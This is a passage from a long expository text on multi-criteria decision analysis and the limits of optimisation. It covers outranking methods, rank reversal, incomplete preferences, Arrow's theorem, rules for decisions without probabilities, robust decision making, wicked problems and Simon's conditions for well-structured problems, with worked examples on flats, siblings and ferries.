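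Real preferences can violate the condition. In Morton's example, a buyer who pays little for a house has money left for parties and enjoys the extra space. After paying a high price, the buyer cannot afford parties, and more space only means more cleaning. Sometimes a better list of criteria solves the problem. A buyer may care less about a nearby swimming pool if there is already a park, because both are places to exercise. The analyst can replace the two with one criterion for exercise. In other cases the formula has to change. Health economists multiply years of life by a factor for their quality instead of adding the two, because zero extra years are worth nothing, whatever their quality.

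Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that the totals rank the options correctly. Treating a 20-point lead as twice as strong a preference as a 10-point lead requires further assumptions about strength of preference. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that Keeney and Raiffa's book does not discuss this property, and that some published applications justify their additive functions by independence alone.

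### Outranking

Some decision makers refuse to trade one criterion against another without limit, for example when harm to health is weighed against cost. In the 1960s the French researcher Bernard Roy and his colleagues developed a different approach, outranking, in a family of methods called ELECTRE. An outranking method compares options in pairs. In a simple version, option a outranks option b if it passes two tests:

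- The criteria on which a is at least as good as b have a large enough share of the total weight.
- There is no criterion on which b beats a by more than a fixed limit, called a veto threshold.

A solution that does better on a criterion gets that criterion's full weight, whether the margin is narrow or wide, so the weights don't measure how much of one criterion the decision maker would give up for another. An analyst can also treat very small differences as ties, since the data may be too imprecise to show that they are real.

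Suppose the renter gives each criterion half the weight, requires at least half the weight for outranking, and sets the veto threshold at 40 points. Flat B outranks A because B has the better journey and loses on affordability by only 35 points. B also outranks C, because it wins on one criterion and loses on the other by too little to trigger the veto. A and C each outrank B, but neither outranks the other, because each loses by 60 points on one criterion. B is the only flat that outranks both of the others, which is a reason to choose it. If the renter required 60% of the weight instead, no flat would outrank any other.

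Roy, in *Paradigms and Challenges*, accepts that "incomparable" may be the most appropriate conclusion about a pair of options, whereas a method that gives every option a total always ranks the two or declares a tie. However, outranking may not produce a usable answer. The comparisons can be circular, and the analyst needs a second procedure to turn them into a recommendation. The thresholds, like weights, are also value judgements.

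### Interactive search

In other methods, the computer proposes an option, the decision maker reacts to it, and the computer uses the reaction to look for another. The decision maker never has to state a complete rule. In one version, which Andrzej Wierzbicki proposed in 1980, the decision maker sets a target for each criterion, and the computer finds the option whose largest shortfall from the targets is smallest.

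If the renter asks for 60 points on both criteria, flat B misses each target by 5, while A and C each miss one by 30, so the computer selects B. The renter may then decide B is too expensive and ask for 80 on affordability and 40 on the journey. The computer now selects A, whose largest shortfall is 10. With suitable targets, this method can select any Pareto-efficient option, including those that no weighted sum would select.

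The renter judges only a few real flats and never has to state a general rate of exchange. But Roy notes that such judgements have only local meaning, because they concern one option or a few similar ones. The renter may also tire of the search and end it too early, and the search leaves no explicit rule for explaining the choice to others.

### Choosing, sorting and ranking

All these methods require a clear idea of the result the decision maker wants. Roy distinguishes three types of result. Choosing reduces the list to one option, or to as few as possible. Sorting puts each option into a category defined in advance, such as projects to approve, approve after minor changes, approve only after major changes, or reject. Ranking puts the options in order, possibly with ties or with some pairs left uncompared. Roy adds that some studies should describe the options and their performance without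 recommending anything.

Choosing the best option requires different information from judging whether each option is acceptable. A town that must award a contract to one of five bidders needs to know only which bid is best, even if all five are mediocre. A regulator reviewing new medicines needs a standard for approval, and may approve all of them or none.

In *What is a decision problem?*, Colorni and Tsoukiàs (2023) build these distinctions into a general definition. They argue that, for an analyst, a decision problem consists of dividing a set of options into classes relevant to the decision maker's concerns. The kind of division depends on whether the analyst compares the options with one another or with an outside standard, and on whether some classes are better than others.

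| | Comparison with one another | Comparison with a standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordered classes** | Ranking | Rating |
| **Unordered classes** | Clustering | Assignment |

Choosing a house is a ranking problem with two classes, the chosen house and the rest. Sending patients to the right hospital departments is an assignment problem, because no department is generally better than another.

Colorni and Tsoukiàs also ask what an analyst can learn only from the client. This includes which attributes matter, meaning those that would lead the client to prefer one of two otherwise identical options, and how the client compares particular options. The analyst can derive weights from these comparisons. For example, if the client prefers an applicant with better grades to one with more experience, grades outweigh experience in that comparison. In an earlier paper with the same title, Colorni and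 Tsoukiàs gave a practical reason to avoid direct questions about importance. Clients often change their answers once they see how those answers affect the ranking.

The earlier paper also distinguishes three sources of difficulty: several values, several people's opinions and several possible futures. The house buyer faces only the first, which the paper calls a compromise problem. The three siblings deciding about their father's care also face the second, which no analysis of one person's preferences can resolve.

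### Different rankings from the same data

If the choice of method is a value judgement, different methods should sometimes rank the same options differently. *Comparison of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods* applied five widely used methods, including ELECTRE, to one example. The rankings differed even though it kept subjective input to a minimum.

The three flats show how this can happen even among similar methods. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, describe nine methods that compare each option with a reference point, such as an imaginary option with the best level of everything. For the flats, that ideal is (90, 90). B is about 49 points from it in a straight line, and A and C are each 60 points away, so B is best. Another method might choose the option furthest from the worst levels, (30, 30). A and C are then best, at 60 points each, while B is about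 35 points away. Wang and Rangaiah attribute differences in rankings to how the methods treat these reference points, and they recommend applying several methods.

Different methods can produce similar rankings. *Measuring Congruence of Ranking Results Applying Particular MCDM Methods* cites a 2008 study by Hajkowicz and Higgins that found strong agreement between methods on water management problems. Nguyen, Pham and Vu (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making (MCDM) Methods*, ranked 30 Vietnamese banks on six criteria and compared the results with an existing rating system, CAMELS. The best method's ranking had a correlation of 0.9996 with the CAMELS ranking, which is what a single swap between two neighbouring banks would produce. This close agreement does not show that either ranking is right, because CAMELS also depends on a judgement about what makes a bank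 sound.

A single method can also reverse its ranking of two options when a third option changes. A program might score the cheapest flat on its list 100, the most expensive 0 and the others proportionally in between, score journey times the same way, and add the two scores. Suppose the list contains the flat at 900 euros with a fifty-minute journey, the one at 1,150 euros with a fifteen-minute journey, and a third flat. If the third flat costs 1,000 euros and has a sixty-minute journey, the 900-euro flat beats the 1,150-euro flat by 122 points to 100. If the third flat instead costs 1,200 euros and has a twenty-minute journey, the 1,150-euro flat wins by 117 to 100. The third flat determines which of the original two ranks higher, even though in each case one of them is cheaper and has a shorter journey than the third.

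Researchers call this rank reversal. It happens here because the program rescales each criterion to the range of the listed options but keeps the weights equal. An analyst using swing weighting would have asked the renter for new weights when those ranges changed.

Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, measured how common such problems are. They reproduced 27 worked examples from the literature, covering 20 methods, and ran three tests on each:

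- They made losing options worse and checked whether the winner stayed first. It did in 26 of the 27 examples.
- They applied the method to two options at a time and checked whether the results ran in a circle. They did not in 23 examples.
- They checked whether these pairwise results added up to the original ranking. They did in only 14.

One of their case studies ranked nine cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin stayed first no matter how much the others deteriorated, but just below it, BNB beat Litecoin, Litecoin beat Ether, and Ether beat BNB. Researchers had chosen the 27 examples to present their methods, so they are not a representative sample of real decisions, but nobody had designed them to make the methods fail. The results are reassuring for someone who needs only a winner, but more worrying for a funding body that ranks fifty applications and funds the top twenty, because a reversal in the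 middle of the list can decide who gets money.

### Preferences that form during the questioning

The methods so far assume that the decision maker has existing preferences that the analyst can find. An experiment in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic, casts doubt on this. It compared two road safety programmes. One would reduce yearly casualties to 500 and cost $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of the participants who chose between the programmes picked the one that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same figures with one cost missing, and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only about 4% would pick the programme that saved more lives.

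Both questions measure the same trade-off between lives and money, so someone with a fixed preference should answer them consistently. The answers probably differ because people look first at the criterion that seems most important when they choose, but pay more attention to quantities when they fill in a number. The programme an analyst recommends could therefore depend on which kind of question they use to elicit weights.

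Roy reaches a similar view from his experience of advising organisations. He writes that decision makers' preferences are seldom well formed, and that alongside firm convictions they have uncertainties, half-held beliefs and contradictions. The study itself resolves some of these and unsettles others. He concludes that there is generally no correct ranking that exists independently of the procedure.

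People also work out which criteria matter while they look at options. Corner, Buchanan and Henig, in *A Dynamic Model For Structuring Decision Problems*, give the example of a driver who wants a car with better acceleration at a reasonable price. On a test drive the new car feels flimsy, so the driver adds safety to the criteria and considers other makes. They cite two large studies of managers' decisions by Paul Nutt, in which the approaches most like this movement between criteria and options were the most successful, although managers used them least. The studies suggest that moving back and forth helps, but they don't prove it, because managers with more time or easier problems may have been more likely to do it.

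New criteria can lead to better options as well as a better ranking. In an example from Colorni and Tsoukiàs, a researcher, Alice, is deciding whether to submit a paper to a very selective conference. A plane ticket is affordable now, but she will be reimbursed only if the paper is accepted, and the price will have risen by the time she finds out. Not submitting is the sensible choice if she dislikes risk, but it frustrates her. When the analyst separates the cost of the ticket from the cost of holding a seat, they find that Alice can pay a small fee to fix the price until the conference decides, an option that a program ranking only her original choices would have missed.

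### Sensitivity analysis and consistency checks

Defenders of these methods accept much of this criticism. Morton writes that where objectives conflict, "no right answer exists", and that the analysis is meant to help people explore the problem and reach a considered decision, which would make a ranking the start of a discussion.

Sensitivity analysis shows how far the numbers can change before the recommendation changes. If the buyer's other weights stay the same, House 2 ranks first when the weight on zone is between 0.45 and about 1.67. House 3 ranks first below that range, and House 1 above it. The buyer gave zone a weight of 0.85, so even a buyer who is very unsure of that figure can be fairly confident in House 2. House 4 ranks first only if the weight on price is more than ten times the buyer's figure. The same technique can settle disagreements. If two partners give zone weights of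 0.6 and 1.2, they don't need to agree on the weight, because both weights put House 2 first.

Consistency checks test whether the answers fit together. If a buyer scores the move from zone C to zone B at 67 points out of 100, that move should feel twice as valuable as the move from B to A. If it does not, the buyer revises the score. The MACBETH software takes only verbal judgements, such as "weak" or "extreme", and flags those that conflict. Asking for the same weight in two ways, by comparing swings and by offering trades, would reveal the kind of discrepancy that Tversky and his colleagues found, but the buyer would still have to decide which answer to keep.

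According to Cabral and colleagues, José Figueira and Roy argue that rank reversal reflects data that do not fully determine the order of the options, and does not invalidate the method. This is plausible for cryptocurrencies with nearly equal scores but less convincing for the two flats, where the reversal came from a rescaling that no renter would have asked for.

Varying the weights does not test the choice of method, however. A renter who compared flats A, B and C under every possible weighting would see A win half the time and C the other half, and would conclude that B was never worth considering. B can win only if the renter also changes the rule for combining scores. Colorni and Tsoukiàs say that before combining any scores, the analyst should ask whether differences on one criterion are comparable with differences on another, whether the criteria are independent, and whether a bad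 enough result on one should rule an option out. The answers narrow down the suitable methods.

### Eliciting preferences with language models

Careful elicitation, such as a swing-weighting interview, takes more time than most people would spend choosing headphones, so researchers have begun to use language models to learn preferences from ordinary conversation. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) has the model question the user, and *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) combines a model with an established method that derives weights by comparing criteria in pairs.

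Jovine and colleagues tested two ways of turning a written description of someone's priorities into a choice. In the first, a language model proposes weights based on the description, and a program scores every option with them. The model then receives the full details of the top-scoring option, critiques it and revises the weights, and the cycle repeats. In the second, the model picks the best option from each of several random batches, then picks an overall winner from those. The team tried both methods on flights, headphones and the 4,938 exam schedules. For each task, an experienced person had written down their priorities and ranked the options they considered most relevant.

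Both methods tended to come closer to that person's ranking than simpler procedures, such as weighting all criteria equally or asking the model to rank the whole list at once. The method based on weights did well only where a weighted sum could represent the person's preferences. To measure this, the researchers drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and counted how often the winning option was one that the person had ranked. This happened about a third of the time for one set of flights, but only about 15 times in 10,000 for the exam schedules. The method based on weights also improved markedly when the researchers removed strict requirements, such as a fixed budget for headphones, from the description. The tournament did about equally well with or without them.

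The researchers also gave the same descriptions to other people, four for each task, and asked them to choose on the writer's behalf. Their best choices were very good, but many chose options that the writer had not ranked at all. Four people per task are too few for a precise comparison with the models, but their disagreement suggests that a few sentences about priorities leave much of the trade-off for the chooser to decide.

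*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) examined how language models make trade-offs that users haven't specified. The study had models choose hotel rooms for users and inferred from the choices how much the models were implicitly willing to pay for each feature. For example, if a model takes a room with a view when it costs 20 euros extra but not when it costs 30, its implied price for the view is between those amounts. These implied prices differed between models. Two travellers with the same wishes could therefore get different rooms from different assistants, based on trade-offs that neither traveller had stated.

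## Theorems and arguments that no solution is best for everyone

Methods for ranking viable solutions work best for one person who can compare any two options, knows how likely each outcome is and has settled what the problem is. Often people cannot compare the options, disagree with one another, have no probabilities for the outcomes, or dispute what the problem is, and then there may be no best solution. These difficulties often occur together, but they have different remedies, and critics have a reply to each.

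### Incomplete preferences

Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Robert Aumann doubted that real people meet this condition, or that they should. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but drops this assumption. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) summarises a version in which a person has a set of utility functions instead of one. The person prefers one gamble to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. If the functions disagree, the person cannot rank the two gambles.

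In the earlier concert example, with a 65% chance of a dry evening, the park is better if utility is proportional to money, and the hall is better if utility is the square root of money. An organiser who is unsure how cautious to be considers both functions and so prefers neither venue. If the park brought in $12,000 on a dry evening instead of $10,000, both functions would favour it and the organiser could choose. One of Aumann's theorems was false as originally stated, and Aumann (1964) corrected it by adding a condition, such as that a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

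Truman Bewley proposed a similar model for uncertain beliefs. The person has one utility function but a set of probabilities, and prefers one option to another only if it does better under every probability in the set.

Ordinary experiments cannot detect incomplete preferences, because they make people choose. Nielsen and Rigotti let their subjects decline. More than 1,300 people compared gambles online, such as one that paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day on a future date was a verb and $14 if it was not. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the answers, and paid people according to the choice the estimate predicted they would make in a question they never saw. Subjects could therefore leave out any comparison they did not want the researchers to rely on. In the main sample, 39% did so at least once, but only in about 3% of all comparisons. The share of people who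 did so at least once rose to 76% when the gambles were more complex and ambiguous.

Most of the difficulty seemed to come from uncertain tastes. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% left out at least one comparison, against 43% of those who were unsure. Telling subjects the exact probability made almost no difference.

When Nielsen and Rigotti made the same people choose, 95% reversed at least one preference they had stated when they were free to decline. Some reversals must be slips, but reversals were most common on the questions that other subjects skipped, which suggests that those comparisons were hard.

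Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that the payment scheme in that experiment did not ensure that answering truthfully was always in the subjects' interest. In their own experiment, 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could either choose a bet or have one picked at random. They also compared each bet with lotteries that offered the same prize with a known probability, and could mark a range of probabilities for which they wanted a coin flip to decide between the bet and the lottery.

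Some combinations of answers are impossible for anyone with complete preferences, even someone who likes to hedge. Suppose a person marks the range from 45% to 55% for both shapes. If their preferences are complete, they must consider a coin flip between either bet and a 55% lottery at least as good as the lottery alone. Someone who likes hedging must then also consider an even mixture of the two coin flips at least as good as the lottery. But exactly one of the two bets wins, so this mixture has a 52.5% chance of winning, which is worse than the lottery's 55%.

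About 73% of the subjects at least once gave answers that complete preferences with a taste for hedging could not explain. The experiment also included two squares and two rectangles of almost the same areas. Subjects picked the larger shape about equally often (58% for the squares and 55% for the rectangles), but unexplained answers were more common for the rectangles, at 28% against 19%. Squares differ only in side length, while one rectangle can be longer but narrower than another. Weighing two attributes seems to make a comparison harder to settle even when it does not make mistakes more likely.

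### Options on a par

These experiments cannot show whether a person who fails to rank two options has overlooked a fact about which is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that sometimes there is no such fact. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. If they were equally good, a dollop of cream that improved the pie would make it better than the sorbet. Yet you may reasonably find the pie with cream better than the plain pie but still not better than the sorbet. The sorbet is then neither better than the plain pie, nor worse, nor equally good.

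Chang concludes that the two desserts are "on a par", a fourth relation in which options differ in value without the difference favouring either one. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang calls this an argument by elimination, so it depends on ruling out every other explanation.

One alternative is that you don't know which dessert is better. Chang replies that you are the authority on what tastes better to you now. If the improvement is too slight for you to be sure of it, more cream will make it clear. People have less authority about careers, but she argues that they can still be practically certain that neither option is better and that the two are not equal. This is less convincing, because a person can be practically certain and wrong, and new facts about a career often settle the matter.

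Vagueness is a more serious rival. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, John Broome compares "better than" with "redder than". Pure red is redder than a reddish orange and bluish purple is not, but for some colours in between there is no definite answer. Broome's main argument uses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French Forces in Britain. Suppose that on Monday he turns down a fairly safe journey to Britain and stays. On Tuesday he takes a more dangerous journey, the only one now available, and so ends up with something definitely worse than the journey he turned down.

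If neither journey is better or worse than staying, both choices were permissible, and it is hard to explain what went wrong. If "better" is only vague, the explanation is that the student made a mistake on one of the two days, although there may be no answer as to which. However the word is made precise, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous one, because otherwise the dangerous journey would be at least as good as the safe one.

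Chang objects that people can settle vague cases arbitrarily, as they might decide where "tall" begins, whereas choosing between a mother and a war does not seem like that. Broome used to rely on a general principle that if Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is not definite that France is not better than Ireland, then France is definitely better. Luke Elson imagined someone who prefers large countries for holidays but otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But that could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome accepts the counterexample, though he considers it contrived and thinks the principle may hold in common cases.

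Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, go further and argue that any two things that can be good at all are comparable in value. One of their arguments starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Suppose that two careers in music differ only by $10 a year, and that the better-paid one just counts as good while the other just misses. A career in law cannot be incomparable with both, because if it is good, it is better than the worse-paid music career, and if it is not good, it is worse than the better-paid one. The same argument works for "very good" and "extremely good", and people can draw such lines almost anywhere, which leaves little room for incomparable options. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, have replied to the arguments from this principle, and the dispute remains open.

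All sides can accept that failing to rank two options is different from finding them equal. A program that records a tie whenever a renter cannot decide between two flats will wrongly rank one above the other if it is discounted by five euros. If the program then offers exchanges one at a time, the renter could end up like the student, with a flat plainly worse than one they had earlier.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

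A group can lack a best option even if each member has complete preferences. Suppose three siblings, Anna, Ben and Clara, are deciding whether their father should live in his own house, a sheltered flat or a care home.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | House | Flat | Care home |
| Ben | Flat | Care home | House |
| Clara | Care home | House | Flat |

Anna and Clara prefer the house to the flat, Anna and Ben prefer the flat to the care home, and Ben and Clara prefer the care home to the house. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the siblings vote on two options first and then vote between the winner and the third, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

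Someone might hope that a better voting rule would avoid the problem. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on rankings can do so without another serious defect. In its usual modern form, the theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into a collective ranking of at least three options. It sets four conditions:

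- The rule works for every possible set of individual rankings, and always produces a collective ranking without gaps or circles.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference prevails whatever the others want.

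No rule meets all four conditions for a finite number of people. The proof shows that any rule that meets the first three has a dictator:

1. Suppose that a group gets its way on option a over option b when everyone else prefers b. Let the group rank a, b, c in that order, and let everyone else put b above both a and c. The collective ranking puts a above b because the group gets its way, and b above c because everyone agrees, so it puts a above c. The others could have ordered a and c either way, so the group always gets its way on a over c. Similar steps extend its power to every pair.
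2. Everybody together always gets their way, by the second condition. Now take any group with this power and split it in two. Let the first part rank the options like Anna, the second part like Ben, and everyone outside the group like Clara. The whole group prefers the flat to the care home, so the flat ranks higher. If the house also ranks above the care home, Anna's part has got its way against everyone else. If it does not, the flat must rank above the house, and Ben's part has got its way against everyone else. One part therefore has all the power of the group.
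3. Splitting the group again and again eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all possible disagreements, but a particular group may still agree, as when three siblings all prefer the flat. It also applies when one person chooses using several criteria. If an analyst knows only how the flats on a renter's list rank on each criterion, every rule for combining those rankings must violate one of the first three conditions or always follow the same criterion.

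### Ways around Arrow's theorem

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting cannot produce a cycle if the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The three homes can be ordered by how much care they provide, with the flat in the middle. Clara's preferences don't meet the second condition, because she puts the flat last. If she ranked the care home first, the flat second and the house third, the flat would beat both alternatives by two votes to one.

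Cycles may also be uncommon. If the three siblings' rankings were random, one combination in eighteen would produce a cycle. But Black's result depends on the options lying along a single line. If people also care about a second dimension, such as cost, majority voting usually has no stable winner.

Another way out is to let the ranking of two options depend on a third. Suppose that three of five committee members rank the options A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, and that a first place earns two points and a second place one. B wins with seven points to A's six and C's two. If C withdraws, A beats B by three votes to two. The points system always gives an answer, but it is prone to the same rank reversal as some methods for weighing criteria.

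The economist Amartya Sen and others stressed a different response. Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the siblings rate the options as follows, and a point means the same for each of them.

| | House | Flat | Care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Clara | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 13 | 18 | 15 |

The flat now has the highest total, and the cycle has disappeared. However, if Clara's feelings are twice as strong as the others', her points should count double, and the care home wins with 25 points to the flat's 18. The ratings cannot show whether Clara's ten points equal Anna's. Swing weighting works for one decision maker because a person can compare swings in rent and journey time by imagining both, but nobody can compare their own feelings with a sibling's that way. People do make rough comparisons between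 their own feelings and others' every day, for example when they give a seat to someone in pain, so ratings do offer a way out of the cycle. Using them still requires a judgement about how much each person's gains matter, and adding up the points is only one view of what is fair.

### Decision rules without probabilities

Suppose a ferry company has to buy a boat before the government decides whether to build a bridge. Its advisers cannot agree on how likely the bridge is. The table shows each boat's profit in millions of euros and how it does under three common rules.

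| Boat | No bridge | Bridge | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, a large ferry | 110 | 0 | **55** | 0 | 40 |
| Y, a tour boat | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** | 70 |
| Z, a smaller ferry | 80 | 25 | 52.5 | 25 | **30** |

If the company treats the two futures as equally likely, it should buy X, which has the highest average. If it wants the best worst case, it should buy Y. Regret is the difference between what a boat earns and what the best boat for that future would have earned. If the company wants to minimize its maximum regret, it should buy Z, whose regret is at most 30 million. Even if the company agrees on every number in the first two columns, it can't decide which boat to buy until it picks a rule.

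Each rule also has an awkward feature:

- Averages depend on how people count futures. If the company distinguishes a toll bridge from a free one, with the same profits, and treats all three futures as equally likely, Z has the highest average.
- The worst-case rule can respond to money that has nothing to do with the choice. If the government promised 50 million in compensation for a bridge, whichever boat the company owned, the rule would switch from Y to Z.
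- The regret rule can respond to an option that nobody would choose. Add a giant ferry that earns 150 million without a bridge and loses 50 million with one. The rule does not pick it, but it switches from Z to X.

The mathematician John Milnor proved in *Games Against Nature* (1954) that no rule can meet ten reasonable-looking conditions at once, including bans on all three of these reactions. A rule of the same general kind that avoided all three would therefore have to violate another of the conditions.

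Followers of Leonard Savage deny that a decision maker ever lacks probabilities. Savage showed in 1954 that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they had a probability for every event. An analyst could find the company's probability by asking whether its director would rather bet on the bridge or on drawing a red ball from an urn in which 40% of the balls are red. If the chance of no bridge is p, boats X, Y and Z have expected profits of 110p, 40 and 25 + 55p respectively. The company should buy Y if p is below about 27%, Z if p is between 27% and 45%, and X if p is higher.

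This reply is strong against a director who has a view but would rather not state it. But Savage's conditions include completeness, so they do not apply to someone who cannot decide between the bridge and the urn. They also do not determine whose probability a group should use. Bewley's model can still help. If the advisers' estimates of p range from 30% to 60%, then Z beats Y on every estimate, so the company can drop Y. X beats Z on some estimates and loses on others, so the model does not settle the choice between them.

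### Robust decision making

Real plans may depend on dozens of uncertain quantities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND developed robust decision making for this situation, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Instead of first agreeing on probabilities and then finding the best plan, analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it would fail. The method usually has five steps:

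1. The people involved list the actions they could take, the results they care about, the uncertain factors and the models that connect them.
2. A computer simulates each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. The analysts mark the futures in which a plan does badly, for example because it costs more than a set limit. A search program then looks for a short description of what those futures have in common.
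4. The analysts change the plan so that it does better in those conditions, often by adding actions that take effect only if warning signs appear.
5. They compare what the plans cost and how they perform across the futures, and repeat the earlier steps if necessary.

Probabilities are used late in the analysis, if at all. The ferry company would need to judge whether the chance of no bridge is above 45%. Advisers who put it at 50% and 80% need not settle their disagreement, because X is the better choice at either probability.

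In *Identifying and Evaluating Robust Adaptive Policy Responses to Climate Change for Water Management Agencies in the American West* (2010), Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to an area east of Los Angeles. The agency's existing plan led to high costs when three things happened together: rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. Letting the agency adapt the plan as conditions changed made high costs less common in the simulations, and a more ambitious version made them rarer still. In this version, the agency would expand its groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, monitor supply and demand, and invest in efficiency and storm water capture if it expected shortages.

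The share of simulated futures in which a plan fails could change if the analysts simulated more dry futures, so it is not the probability that the plan will fail. The limit above which a cost counts as high is also a choice, and a poorer town might set it lower. Robust decision making therefore does not produce a plan that is best by every standard, though it reduces how much people must agree on before they act. Its main advantage over the simple rules is that it can lead to new plans instead of only choosing from the existing list.

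### Wicked problems

So far, people have known what their options are and which results matter. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that in public policy even this is in dispute. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, contrast "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, with "wicked" ones, such as reducing street crime. They list ten properties of wicked problems, which fall into three groups:

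- What the problem is: it has no definitive formulation, it can be a symptom of another problem, and people can explain it in several ways, each of which suggests a different remedy.
- What counts as solving it: no complete list of possible solutions exists, solutions are better or worse instead of true or false, no final test shows whether one has worked, and no rule tells planners when to stop.
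- What happens when planners act: every attempt has lasting consequences, every problem is essentially unique, and planners are responsible for the harm their mistakes cause.

Street crime shows how the first group affects the rest. Someone who blames it on too few police will want to hire more officers, while someone who blames it on a lack of jobs will want to spend the same money on training. They would also measure success differently. An optimiser could find the best patrol routes, but only after the first person's view had prevailed.

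Rittel and Webber write that talk of optimal solutions to social problems makes no sense "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". If a city fixes its budget, its list of measures and the crimes it will count, a best plan may exist. They object to presenting that plan as the solution to crime, because most of the dispute was about which budget, measures and crimes to choose.

Later writers complain that the category of wicked problems is too broad. Many of the ten properties also fit ordinary decisions. Surgery has lasting consequences, every patient is in some way unique, and surgeons are responsible for their mistakes, yet appendicitis has a good treatment. Guy Peters, in *What Is So Wicked About Wicked Problems?* (2017), argues that many problems called wicked do not meet a strict definition. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe, in *Problematizing 'Wickedness'* (2019), reject the division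 between wicked and tame problems and prefer degrees of structure. Simon had already argued in 1973 that ill-structured problems are not a separate kind.

John Alford and Brian Head suggest a more useful classification in *Wicked and Less Wicked Problems* (2017). They ask separately how well people understand the problem and its solution, and how far those involved differ in knowledge, interests and values. This distinguishes problems that might otherwise all be called wicked. A disease that doctors do not understand may need research, although everyone wants to cure it, while the siblings may understand their father's options perfectly and need to negotiate.

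### Optima that depend on a value judgement

A best option is at least as good as every other. On a finite list, one always exists if the comparisons have no gaps and no circles. A gap can leave several unbeaten options but no best one, like the park and the hall for the undecided organiser. A circle can leave every option beaten by another, as in the siblings' vote. In both cases no best option exists, so more computing power cannot find one. A program that still names a winner relies on something beyond the comparisons, such as a tie-breaking rule or an order of voting.

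In other cases, an optimum exists once someone has answered a value question. Suppose a council wants to build one fire station on a road with three equally large villages, at kilometres 0, 2 and 12. The average distance to the villages is smallest if the station is at kilometre 2, and the longest distance is smallest if it is at kilometre 6. Both problems are structured and have unique answers, but the last village is ten kilometres from the first site and only six from the second. A computer can calculate both sites and show what each village gains or loses, but the council has to decide whether the average or the longest distance matters more.

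The same problem can move from one group to the other. The siblings' votes produce no winner, but their ratings do once the siblings agree on how to compare them. A single person may also fill a gap in their own preferences. Chang believes people can do this by committing themselves, so the student who commits himself to his mother gains a new reason to stay. Broome replies that some options may remain impossible to rank even after such commitments. Software can prompt the user for the missing judgement, but if it fills the gap with a default, the student's reason to stay is no longer one he gave himself.

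## Studies of whether structure lies in the problem or in the solver

The council with three villages had to choose whether to minimize the average or the longest distance before a computer could find a site for its fire station. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) argued that nearly every problem needs similar preparation. He asked whether computer programs can work only on "well structured" problems, his term for roughly what Gorry and Scott Morton called structured ones. He observed that people usually define ill-structured problems by what they lack.

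### Simon's six conditions

Simon thought it impossible to define a well-structured problem formally. Instead he listed six conditions that people had proposed at one time or another, and called a problem well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of them:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between that it might reach or consider. Simon calls such a representation a problem space.
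3. The solver can represent the legal moves from one state to another, and also the moves that it might only think about.
4. Everything the solver can learn about the problem fits into one or more problem spaces.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the solver's picture of what each action does is completely accurate.
6. All this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

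The missionaries and cannibals puzzle meets all of these conditions. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber any missionaries on either bank. A state consists of the number of missionaries on the near bank, the number of cannibals there and the position of the boat, so there are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. A program can list them, try every crossing and find that the shortest solution takes eleven trips. The fifth condition doesn't arise because the puzzle doesn't involve a real river.

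The sixth condition makes the others depend on who is solving the problem. What counts as practicable varies with the solver's computing power and, Simon adds, its patience. A problem can therefore meet all the conditions for one solver but not for another.

### Theorem proving, chess and the design of a house

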